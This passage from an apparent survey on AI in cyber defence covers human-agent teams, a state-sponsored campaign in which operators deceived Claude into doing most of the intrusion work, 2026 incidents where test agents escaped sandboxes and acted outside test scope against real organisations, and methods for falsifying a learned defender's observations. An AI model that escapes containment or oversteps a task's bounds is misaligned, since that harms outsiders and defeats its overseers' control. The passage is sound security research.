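Suppose the agent gets 90 of 100 alerts right and the analyst can overrule it. If the analyst corrects 6 of its mistakes but overturns 4 of its right answers, the team gets 92 right. If the analyst corrects the same 6 but overturns 8 right answers, the team gets 88, fewer than the agent alone. The analyst's accuracy on the cases they overrule therefore matters more than their overall accuracy. Even a mediocre analyst can improve on a very good agent's results by overruling it only when they have information it lacks.

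The person and the agent also have to make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, compared with 10% if they miss the same attacks.

One experiment described earlier does meet the definition, but only under one division of labour. When ContextBuddy chose which data people saw, they classified more alerts correctly than they or the assistant did alone, although they beat the assistant by only about six answers out of 52. When the same people could change the assistant's selection, they did worse than the assistant alone, perhaps partly because they were tired.

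Whether a human-agent team does better than the system alone can also depend on how an experiment weighs missed attacks against false alarms. In the model from *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, having an analyst review every alert lowers the detection rate from 98.4% to 88.5% and the false-alarm probability from 14.3% to 0.7%. If 100 of 10,000 events are attacks, the team misses about 10 more attacks than the system alone but raises about 1,350 fewer false alarms. At that attack rate, the team is better unless one missed attack is worse than about 136 false alarms.

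### People and cognitive agents in the same game

Comparing people with agents requires a version of the agents' task that people can play. *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) introduced one called the Interactive Defense Game, which runs on the CybORG simulator. The player sees a table listing each machine's address, subnet, latest detected activity and apparent level of compromise. They select a machine, choose to monitor, analyse, remove or restore, then see how many points they lost in that round and in total.

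Du, Prebot and Gonzalez (2024), in *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, had 120 people play seven episodes of 25 steps each. Each person faced one of CAGE 2's two scripted attackers, the direct B-line or the wider-ranging Meander. Separately, simulated defenders played the same scenario. These were cognitive agents, which imitate the way people learn from experience. They don't train a neural network. Instead, they store each situation with the action they took and its result. To judge an action, an agent recalls what happened when it took that action before and calculates

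V = Σ pᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is a past result and pᵢ is the probability of recalling it. It then takes the action with the highest V. Suppose restoring a server was followed by losses of 1, 1 and 11 points, and the agent recalls these with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. V is then −3. If the memory of the bad result fades to a probability of 0.05, V rises to −1.5, and the agent becomes more willing to restore the server again.

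People lost more points against B-line than against Meander but also improved more against B-line. The cognitive agents showed the same pattern but learned much more slowly, over 2,000 episodes. Du and colleagues were testing whether the agents behave like people, and each defender played alone, so the experiment lacks the team score needed to test complementarity. In a team, an agent that makes decisions like its human partner may be easier to predict, but it may also miss the same attacks.

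The same researchers then studied teams in *Experimental Evaluation of Cognitive Agents for Collaboration in Human-Autonomy Cyber Defense Teams* (Du, Prébot, Malloy, Fang and Gonzalez, 2025), a follow-up listed in the newsletter of their laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University (DDMLab, 2025). In this kind of experiment, researchers can compare several software teammates, by points lost or by how far people trust them, to find out which one people work with best. To find out whether a person should have a software teammate at all, they also have to let the person and the agent each defend the same network alone.

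### Six teams at a NATO exercise

The most realistic trial took place in November 2022 at Cyber Coalition, NATO's annual cyber defence exercise in Estonia. Blakely, Billings and colleagues gave a prototype agent to three randomly chosen teams out of six (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, 2023). Each team ran the computer systems of an imaginary military base and monitored the simulated power grid that supplied them. A power cut of more than ten minutes could take critical systems offline. The teams worked remotely from several countries, had not seen the networks beforehand, and attacked one another while defending themselves.

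The agent came from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It collected data from the network, mapped how attack patterns, traffic and machines were related, and advised the teams on what to do next. The researchers judged its value by the teams' own reports and by how long the teams' systems stayed up.

Argonne National Laboratory reported that all six teams kept their grids running, so that outcome couldn't distinguish the three teams with the agent from the three without it. Total uptime could still have differed, but six teams are too few for a convincing comparison. Even if the teams with the agent had taken the top three places, that would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three teams from six. The probability doubles to one in ten if the test also allows for the agent making teams worse.

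The teams also affected one another's results. If the agent left its team with more time to attack, the other teams' uptime could fall even if the agent did nothing for defence. The self-reports could be biased because the teams knew whether they had the agent. The agent never defended a base alone, so the trial could show at most that it helped people.

A trial this small is better suited to finding practical problems than to measuring benefits. Blakely and colleagues report that the trial showed where the prototype's automated responses and its interactions with operators needed work. Such problems are hard to find in a simulator without operators.

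### People in the agent's place

A larger experiment, from October 2026, produced exact scores but did not test human-agent teams. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), people took over the role of an automated defender in a game with six network nodes, each representing a weak point in a cloud system and holding some of the data. In each of 40 rounds, the defender chose one node to protect while an RL attacker, a deep Q-network, chose one to attack. The attack succeeded only if the defender had chosen a different node. The score for a round was the share of all the data that stayed protected.

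All participants saw the possible payoffs and, after each round, the attacker's move. Half of them also saw forecasts of what the attacker might do next, calculated as

P(s′ | s, d) = Σₐ P(s′ | s, d, a) π(a | s).

Here s is the present state, d is the defender's choice, and π(a | s) is the predicted probability that the attacker makes move a. If the attacker is expected to choose the database with probability 0.7 and the web server with probability 0.3, protecting the web server leaves a 0.7 chance of losing the database, while protecting the database leaves a 0.3 chance of losing the web server. Participants saw the probabilities on the display and made the choice themselves.

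The 80 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and said they worked in software or IT, though not necessarily as security analysts. The two versions of the game appeared as separate listings on the same morning, and each person played whichever one they accepted. Because assignment was not random, the groups may have differed from the start.

The group with forecasts protected an average of 85.9% of the data, and the group without them protected 85.3%. The difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.9, so the study found no reliable overall gain from the forecasts, though a small benefit remains possible. With 40 people per group, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large, about 0.63 standard deviations. Aref and colleagues estimate that a study looking for an effect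 of 0.3 standard deviations would need about 175 people per group.

Scores on this scale also can't differ much, because the defender can lose only one node per round. If both sides chose at random, the defender would lose the attacked node five times out of six and still protect 1 − (5/6 × 1/6) = 86% of the data on average. Participants achieved practically the same score, so their result is less impressive than it sounds. They weren't necessarily guessing, though, since the attacker became more purposeful as the game went on.

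People with forecasts finished in a median of 255 seconds, compared with 342 for people without them. They may have used the forecasts to focus on the most likely targets, or followed the numbers without thinking much about them. Showing some people wrong forecasts would help distinguish these explanations, since only those who followed the numbers blindly should do much worse.

### What the averages hid

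Aref and colleagues ran two automated defenders, one of which used the forecasts in its learning, through the same 40 rounds. The people did better in the first ten rounds, the automated defenders in the next ten, and the people again in the last twenty. In the final ten rounds, people with forecasts had the highest average, followed by people without them, the automated defender with forecasts and the one without. The differences were small and the spread within each group was wide, so the order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

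According to the paper, timing mattered because the attacker moved mostly at random early on and later mostly followed what it had learned. The paper also says that the random rounds dominate the 40-round average, but its figures don't quite support this. The attacker chose 66% of its moves at random in the first ten rounds and 32%, 16% and 8% in the three later stages, an average of about 30% over all 40 rounds.

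The automated defenders were also exploring at random on the same schedule and had at most 40 rounds to learn. By contrast, Mujtaba and colleagues trained their CAGE 2 defender for 500,000 steps. The comparison therefore shows how people and RL agents cope with an unfamiliar game from the beginning, but not whether people would beat a fully trained agent.

The clearest result is that participants repeated a choice more often than chance after a success and less often than chance after a failure. After a successful defence, they protected the same node again 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they did so 13% of the time with forecasts and 8% without. A random choice would repeat the node 17% of the time, and the automated defenders showed no comparable pattern. Aref and colleagues connect this habit with prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more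 heavily than equal gains. They acknowledge that a simple rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss would produce the same pattern.

The habit helps against an attacker that keeps returning to the same node but hurts against one that moves on after a failed attempt. An agent without the habit would make different mistakes from a person, which is one of the conditions for complementarity. A team experiment could test whether the agent's advice corrects the habit or people ignore the advice after a win.

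### The record in other fields

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of many experiments, found that on average, combinations of people and AI did not beat the better of the two working alone. According to Aref and colleagues' summary, the problem lay mainly in decision-making tasks. Judging an alert and choosing whether to isolate a server are both decisions, so without evidence from the task itself, a security team should not expect people and AI together to outperform the better of the two.

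The result is less discouraging than it may seem, because an average over many experiments can include successful teams, and a SOC can choose a division of labour that suits its own work. The comparison with the better party also relies on hindsight. An organisation that doesn't yet know whether its analysts or its agent will handle a new kind of attack better may reasonably want both, even if the pair does slightly worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In small experiments, luck tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores, which makes that score harder for the team to beat.

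Gonzalez and Heidari (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that complementarity is achievable in dynamic decision-making, where each choice affects the next, as in network defence. They report no defence experiment. Their argument is plausible because a long incident gives the person and the agent more chances to correct each other than a single judgement does, though it also gives them more chances to compound a mistake.

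A team's performance depends heavily on whether people can tell when the agent is right. Aref and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which teams did beat both the people and the AI alone. Explanations didn't add to that gain and only made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. In the earlier example with 100 alerts, a persuasive explanation might stop the analyst from overruling 4 right answers but also from correcting 6 wrong ones. Another study they cite, by Nguyen and colleagues (2025), found that displaying the AI's confidence helped people when that confidence was accurate and hurt them when it wasn't.

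Small details of the display can have similar effects in security work. In simulated SOC sessions, *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could lead people to rely too much on an alert-sorting tool or to persistently distrust it. Two trials of the same agent could therefore produce opposite results on complementarity because their interfaces differ. All these studies concern teammates meant to help, and a deliberately deceptive one is a separate danger.

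### Tasks that suit a team

A team is most likely to do well when each member can see something the other can't. In the trial by Nyberg and colleagues, for example, people's advantage was recognising false alarms. An agent could watch the whole network and propose isolations, while a person checked whether each one made sense given what the office staff were doing. To count as complementary, this team would have to achieve a lower cost than people alone, because people did much better than the agents in the trial.

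Having an agent choose which alerts an analyst reads is also promising, because one analyst can't read them all. The agent can help even if the analyst is more accurate on each alert. In the experiments on the deferral system L2DHF, the simulated analyst never made a mistake, so the benefit came entirely from spending the analyst's limited time on the right alerts.

Human-agent teams are less useful when both members see the same information and must decide quickly. Participants in the six-node game took about 9 seconds per round with forecasts and 11 without, while the automated defenders finished all 40 rounds in less than a tenth of a second. If a trained agent were also more accurate, a person choosing from the same display would mostly add delay.

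### The missing comparisons

Few defence experiments measure everything needed to test these expectations.

| Experiment | Person alone | Agent alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBuddy, choosing evidence for novices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network of 37 virtual machines (Nyberg and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interactive Defense Game, 2024 experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| NATO exercise | Yes, as teams | No | Yes |
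| Six-node game | Yes | Yes, but barely trained | No |

The quickest improvement would be to add human-agent teams to an experiment that already tests humans and agents separately. Nyberg and colleagues' network is a good candidate because its cost measure covers both the attack and the disruption that defenders cause. Researchers could randomly assign analysts to defend it alone or with a trained agent, and also test the agent alone. They could also vary whether the analyst or the agent acts first, since the ContextBuddy results suggest that how a team is arranged matters as much as who is in it.

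Trials in working SOCs are also hard to score because nobody knows the right answer to every alert. Domingues's live trial fed analysts' final labels back to the software as corrections. If researchers also score the trial against those labels, the analyst is right by definition and no human-agent team can do better than the analyst. Researchers would need to investigate alerts later, or plant attacks without telling the analysts, to find cases where the software was right and the analyst was wrong.

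The comparison should also use a strong agent. The tests with people described here used small policy networks, cognitive agents or early prototypes, none of them comparable to the best language models of late 2026. A team that beats a weak agent may lose to a stronger one working alone, so researchers would have to repeat the agent-alone condition as models improve. That is easy, since they can rerun the software on the same recorded scenarios without recruiting anyone. Finding enough analysts is harder, because even a simple comparison between analysts with and without an agent would need 350 people, at 175 per group.

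## How human-agent teams change attacks and the contest with defenders

Attackers also work with AI agents, and they can tell more easily than defenders whether that work succeeds. An attacker soon learns whether an attempt to enter a machine worked, while an analyst may never learn whether a closed alert was a real attack. This difference affects how developers train attack agents and which side gains more from them.

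### From simulated attackers to language models

The first learned attackers worked much like the policy networks that defend CAGE 2. In a simulator, an RL attacker chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as scanning a machine or exploiting a service, and earns a reward when it takes over another machine. It can't read a document it finds or write a new program, and it usually needs more training to attack a different network. Researchers still train such attackers, including Trident's, to look for weaknesses in a learned defender.

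Language models don't have these limits. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) traces the models' progress. In 2024, single agents running GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of known flaws when given the published descriptions, but did poorly on unknown flaws. Teams of specialised agents later did better on those. At first, agents also needed special software to guide them through attacks on several machines, but the strongest models increasingly manage without it.

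RL is now a later stage in training these models. The developer gives a language model a task whose result software can check, such as recovering hidden text from a vulnerable program, and rewards successful attempts. This reward is simple to write and close to what an attacker wants. A defender's reward is much harder to write. CAGE 2's reward formula, for example, leaves out stolen data.

### The division of labour in a real campaign

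The most detailed public account of a human-agent attack team is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

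| Part of the attack | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Named the organisations | Found the valuable systems inside them |
| Planning | Built the framework that divided the attack into small tasks | Chose technical steps based on what they had found |
| Execution | Very little | Searched networks, tested weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted data |
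| Judgement | Approved the riskiest steps and checked the results | Reported their findings, sometimes wrongly |

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. People mainly approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the agents worked on a database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

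At ten minutes of review for every four hours of agent work, one person could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once. The real number would be lower, because this estimate leaves out the time people spent building the framework and checking results. Anthropic also saw only what passed through its own service, so it had to infer the human effort from the pace and volume of requests.

The attackers kept a human in the loop for a few decisions and let the agents do everything else, much as Kang and colleagues propose for defenders.

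People also had to step in when the agents were wrong. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They are less of an obstacle when the attacker can easily check a result, for example by trying a password, than when someone has to judge whether a stolen document matters. Models have also improved a lot since 2025.

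The operators also had to deceive the agent, Claude. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and gave it tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Attackers who run an open model without safeguards against misuse can skip this step.

### Two competitions

Competitions allow better comparisons than a single campaign because everyone attempts the same tasks. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams look for weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable systems and prove they succeeded by submitting a piece of hidden text called the flag.

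NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest run by the training company Hack The Box, had 36 challenges in nine fields. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, an analysis of the results covered 958 human-only teams and 120 teams of AI agents supervised by humans. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall and 1.69 times among the top 5% of each group, but the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

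The overall figure probably exaggerates what agents add, since more than half the human teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams had about a twofold advantage, if the solve rate means challenges solved per team. Teams also chose which group to enter, so the AI teams may have been more experienced or more committed.

The AI teams' advantage narrowed at the top partly because the number of challenges was limited. The AI teams left three unsolved, so their maximum was 33, and they couldn't have had a 3.2-fold advantage over human teams that solved more than ten. The best human team also came from a group eight times as large, which had more chances of an exceptional result. The contest is good evidence that agents help weaker teams a lot, but less convincing evidence that experts gain little from them. The top AI teams finished challenges several times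 faster than the top human teams, although AI teams were slightly slower across all teams.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 participants in a smaller contest, a 24-hour university event with 17 newly written challenges. Participants could use an AI assistant, and the researchers analysed 2,299 chat messages. They also ran four agent frameworks, each with three Claude models, on the same challenges without human help. The best of the twelve combinations earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, in about a fifth of the human teams' cumulative running time. It cost $96.32 to run.

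Tang and colleagues conclude that people's prompting was often the bottleneck. Under time pressure, teams handed over whole tasks instead of working through them with the assistant. Experts gave it technical details, while novices often left these out or repeated a request, hoping for a better answer. But the autonomous agents also ran their own tools, and the frameworks with better tools did best, so prompting may not explain the whole gap.

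The human competitors were also fairly inexperienced. Of the 41 participants, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. Second place went to the best of twelve combinations, and the weaker models did poorly in every framework. Still, many of these teams would have earned more points by letting the agent work alone, which counts against the assumption that a person always improves an attack agent.

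People and agents found different challenges difficult, which is one condition for them to complement each other. Tang and colleagues suggest letting the agent run on its own while a person occasionally redirects it and checks its results, much as the espionage group did. Neither contest tested whether this works better than both a person alone and an agent alone, because NeuroGrid had no agents working alone and the university study compared autonomous agents with people who already had AI help.

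### Why a defended network is harder

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams know that every challenge has a solution, and they know they have found it when they get the flag. They can usually fail as often as they like because nobody is trying to remove them from the system. In a company network, a failed attempt may raise an alert, the defenders may change the network during the attack, and the attacker has to work out which data are worth stealing.

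In tests from spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. But *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that it struggled against a hardened network with active defences.

The gap between contests and real networks has narrowed since then. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved its hardest practice network, in which nobody had planted a flaw. Agents can therefore succeed without a designer guaranteeing a way in, though evading an alert defender for weeks is a separate skill.

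### When test agents reached real systems

In 2026, several AI companies found that their attack agents had entered real systems during security tests. The intrusions were accidental, but they provide evidence about how well people can supervise such agents.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases found in a review of the company's own tests, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In all four, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

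In AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Both Anthropic's and AISI's tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

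Human mistakes were only part of the cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A person who gives an attack agent a goal and a boundary therefore can't count on the agent to stay within the boundary.

Supervisors also noticed the problem late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant set. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts, from which an automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 77 years of full-time work, so people have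 to rely on software to supervise agents on this scale.

A criminal may not care if an agent breaks into the wrong company. A spy agency has more reason to care, since every extra victim makes discovery more likely and could provoke another government. Poor control is the biggest problem for organisations that use attack agents to test their own defences, because they can be held responsible if an agent mistakenly harms an outsider.

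### Do attackers gain more?

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September 2026 that AI helps attackers more than defenders, at least for now. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the rest of the argument. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and automated systems handle such signals well. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption the defender wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

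Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, agrees and adds that an AI product can't approve a budget or find a time to install updates. But he points out that a company director can settle such matters in an afternoon, which suggests that some of the obstacles are managerial and needn't last.

Chismon's contrast is most convincing for responses on live networks, but it is too sharp for some other tasks. Attackers have no clear success signal when deciding which stolen data to keep, and the espionage group left that decision to people. Finding and repairing software flaws has a fairly clear signal, because developers can test a patch before releasing it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, accordingly lists making systems harder to attack among the ways AI could help defenders.

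### The attackers' advantages

Attackers can tolerate failure, but only if nobody reacts to it. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts gets in with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the defender notices 5% of failed attempts and permanently blocks the attacker after noticing one, the attacker's chance falls to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.29,

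however many attempts they planned. A criminal can accept those odds and move to another company, while a spy who needs one particular network can't.

In November 2026 the NCSC reported that the agent frameworks criminals were using searched exhaustively and cheaply but were noisy and therefore easy to detect. It warned that future frameworks might be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

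Attackers also don't need anyone else's approval, although careful ones add approval steps of their own. The espionage group's approvals took minutes because the person reviewing the findings could decide at once. If a defender needs two hours to prepare a firewall change and five days to get it approved, an agent that prepares the change instantly only cuts the total from 122 hours to 120. The defender would save much more time by agreeing in advance which changes the agent may make alone, but would have to accept some wrongful shutdowns.

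AI both strengthens and weakens the attacker's advantage of choosing when to attack. Agents make it easy to attack at night or soon after someone discovers a flaw, and the NCSC now wants organisations to install security updates within hours. But defensive agents also work at night, and if they can isolate a machine without waking anyone, a night attack is less attractive than before.

### The defenders' advantages

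Many defenders know their own network no better than an intruder does, although they should. The NCSC warns that agents can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that has gone unnoticed for years. In the espionage campaign, Claude mapped one victim's internal network by itself. An organisation can run the same kind of search first, with full access and no need to hide, but this helps only if someone fixes what the search finds.

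Defenders can also rehearse on a copy of their own network. Several of the frameworks that criminals now use began as tools for authorised testing, and a company can run them against the copy to train both its analysts and its defensive agents. Attackers can practise on the same commercial software, but usually not on the company's exact configuration. The copy has to be properly isolated from the internet, as the accidents of 2026 show.

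The defenders' most important advantage is that they can redesign the network. They can remove an old server, separate the office from the factory, or require a second proof of identity so that a stolen password is useless on its own. One such change can defeat many attackers at once, including those with better agents. But these changes are slow and expensive, and often need the approvals that Chismon and Heaton describe.

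### Short-run and long-run effects

In the short run, attackers probably gain more. They can use a new model as soon as they get access to it, while defenders have to test it, connect it to their systems and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The figures from early November were still mixed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, but officials had seen no matching rise in exploitation.

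Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of these may have replaced manual attacks, so the total number of attacks may have risen by less. None of the attacks exploited new kinds of weakness, and the agency thinks ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

One victim was the European Commission, which on 22 October detected an attack involving a public AI tool. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*), so its own response may have caused part of the disruption. The risk of such disruption makes defenders reluctant to let an agent act alone.

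The long-run balance between attackers and defenders depends on whether defenders remove weaknesses faster than new ones appear. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws that current models can find, its maker fixes 100 a month, and new code adds 20 a month. The backlog disappears in just over a year. If new code adds 120 a month instead, the backlog grows. Better models may also reveal flaws that nobody could find before, and a fix protects customers only after they install it.

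These conditions favour large software companies and organisations that update quickly. A small firm without security staff may face the new attack agents for years before it benefits from the defensive ones. If a factory depends on equipment whose maker no longer issues updates, the flaws AI finds in it will not be patched, so the owner has to isolate or replace the equipment.

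## How attackers can defeat a learned defender

When a company relies on a learned defender to respond to attacks, attackers can also look for weaknesses in the defender's policy. Once training ends, the policy assigns the same probabilities to its actions whenever it receives the same observation. An attacker who finds a situation that the policy handles badly can therefore recreate it repeatedly.

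### Worst-case return

Adversarial robustness is the return a defender gets against the worst attacker in a stated set. If J(π, ν) is the expected return of defender π against attacker ν, and N is the set of attackers, then

robustness of π = min over ν in N of J(π, ν).

A defender that scores −10 against each of three attackers is more robust than one that scores −2, −2 and −20. The second has the better average, −8, but an attacker who can choose a method will choose the one that makes it score −20. Competitions mostly reward averages. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the CAGE 2 score adds up the rewards against the three scripted attackers over three game lengths.

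Robustness also differs from generalisation, the ability to defend unfamiliar networks. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) presents KEEP, a CAGE 4 defender designed to protect networks it has never seen. CAGE 4 partly tests this ability by changing the number of machines on each subnet between episodes. But its standard attacker uses the same strategy in every episode, so a good score is weak evidence that a defender can stop an attacker with a different strategy.

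The result depends heavily on which attackers are used in the test. In *No One Architecture Fits All*, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested learned defenders that were no longer being updated against RL attackers trained for each network and language models used without further training. Each attacker had 200 attempts per network, and an attempt succeeded if it disrupted at least one machine.

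| Network | Best RL attacker | Best language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, defended by H-MARL Expert | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| CyberWheel, 100 hosts | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| CyberWheel, 1,010 hosts | 0.0% | 55.0% |

On the largest network, a test with only RL attackers would have given the defender a perfect result. Those attackers always broke into a machine but gained root access in at most 3.5% of episodes. The best language model, with only 8 billion parameters, gained it in 91%, so the RL attackers failed because of their training rather than the defender. A robustness test can therefore overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, since a more damaging attacker may exist outside the set tested.

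The set of attackers can grow in several ways. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) combines a language model, which sets the attacker's goal every 20 steps, with a PPO controller, which chooses each action. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) gives the attacker new actions and trains it to use them against existing defenders.

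A low return may also mean that the attacker is strong, and not that the defender is weak. To separate the two, researchers can calculate the defender's regret against an attacker ν,

regret = max over π′ of J(π′, ν) − J(π, ν),

which is how much better the best possible defender would have done. If the best possible defender would lose 90 points and the actual one loses 100, there is little to fix. Nobody can usually calculate the first term exactly, but even a rough comparison helps.

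### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants. An attack is *white-box* if the attacker can inspect the defender's policy and *black-box* otherwise. The table below groups attacks by what the attacker controls.

| Control over | When the attack happens | Main obstacle for a real intruder |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's observations | While the defender is running | Readings come from sensors the intruder doesn't fully control |
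| The opponent's behaviour | While the defender is running | Finding the right behaviour may take many attempts |
| The training process | Before deployment or during retraining | The intruder has to reach the data, simulator or finished model |

Some attacks belong to two rows. An intruder who falsifies observations while the defender is still learning also corrupts its training.

### Falsifying what the defender sees

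The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with the standard model of these attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element, B, to the ordinary version. B(s) is the set of observations that the attacker can present when the true state is s. The attacker picks one of them, ν(s), and the defender chooses its action with probability

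π(a | ν(s)).

The network then moves to its next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The defender chooses its action a based on the false state, but the consequences depend on the true state s. The defender's worst-case return is the lowest it can get under any choice of ν.

One false observation can affect the rest of the episode. Suppose an intruder in CAGE 2 has user rights on a server and hides the alert for a single step. The defender monitors the network instead of removing the intruder, who then gains root access. The defender has to restore the server and loses points for every step until it does. The intruder may also have used the server to reach the next machine. Even if all later observations are accurate, the defender is now in a situation it would otherwise have avoided and may rarely have encountered in training.

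Neural networks are vulnerable partly because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a policy prefers "remove" to "monitor" by a margin of 0.4, and this margin is a weighted sum of 100 inputs whose weights have an average size of 0.1. Moving every input by 0.05 in the harmful direction changes the margin by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is enough to reverse the choice. A deep network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it behaves like one over short distances. The fast gradient sign method relies on this:

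false observation = s + ε × sign(∇L).

L is a loss that rises as the policy moves away from its chosen action, ∇L measures how each input affects that loss, and ε is the size of the change. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an agent driving a simulated car. On a motorway, the agent's mean reward fell from 30.6 to 5.9, and its collision rate rose from 0.03 to 0.50.

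Network intruders can't copy this attack directly. They would need to write to the policy's inputs, and anyone with that much access to the defence system could probably switch it off. Ordinary intruders influence the inputs through traffic and logs. They can scan a machine to raise an alert, work slowly to avoid one, or delete records from a machine they control, though a central log may already have a copy. Many inputs are also yes-or-no entries, such as whether a machine seems compromised, which can't be changed by 0.05.

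A realistic B(s) therefore contains only the observations that an intruder could cause by acting on the network. It is smaller than the sets in most studies of images or driving, because one action may change several readings together and may expose the intruder. But the individual changes can be larger. A single missing alert makes a compromised machine look clean, so a defender that withstands small numerical changes could still fail.

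Causing false alarms may be an easier way to defeat the defender. In CAGE 4, simulated employees already set off some by accident, and Rice and colleagues found that only 45.6% of KEEP's restores were on machines with an intruder. Because a restore occupies an agent for several steps, an intruder who deliberately triggered alerts on unimportant machines might keep the defender busy while attacking elsewhere. An intruder could plausibly do this, although Rice and colleagues didn't test it.

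### Falsifying what the defender learns from

In the early network experiments, the attacker falsified the defender's observations during training. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) used an emulated network of 32 machines in which a central program controlled all the switches. To keep as many machines as possible safe and connected to a critical server, the defender could isolate machines, reconnect them or move the server. Without interference, two defenders trained with different algorithms saved 21 and 20 machines.

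Han and colleagues first let the attacker reverse the sign of 5% of the rewards. This delayed learning, sometimes considerably, but the two defenders still found the best actions. In a second test, the attacker made one clean machine look compromised and one compromised machine look clean at each step, choosing the machines to steer the defender away from the action it currently rated best. Under this attack, the defenders saved an average of only 3.3 and 4.9 machines. The reversed rewards probably did less harm because the defenders could outweigh them with correct rewards from similar situations, whereas the false readings interfered with the defender's best action every time.

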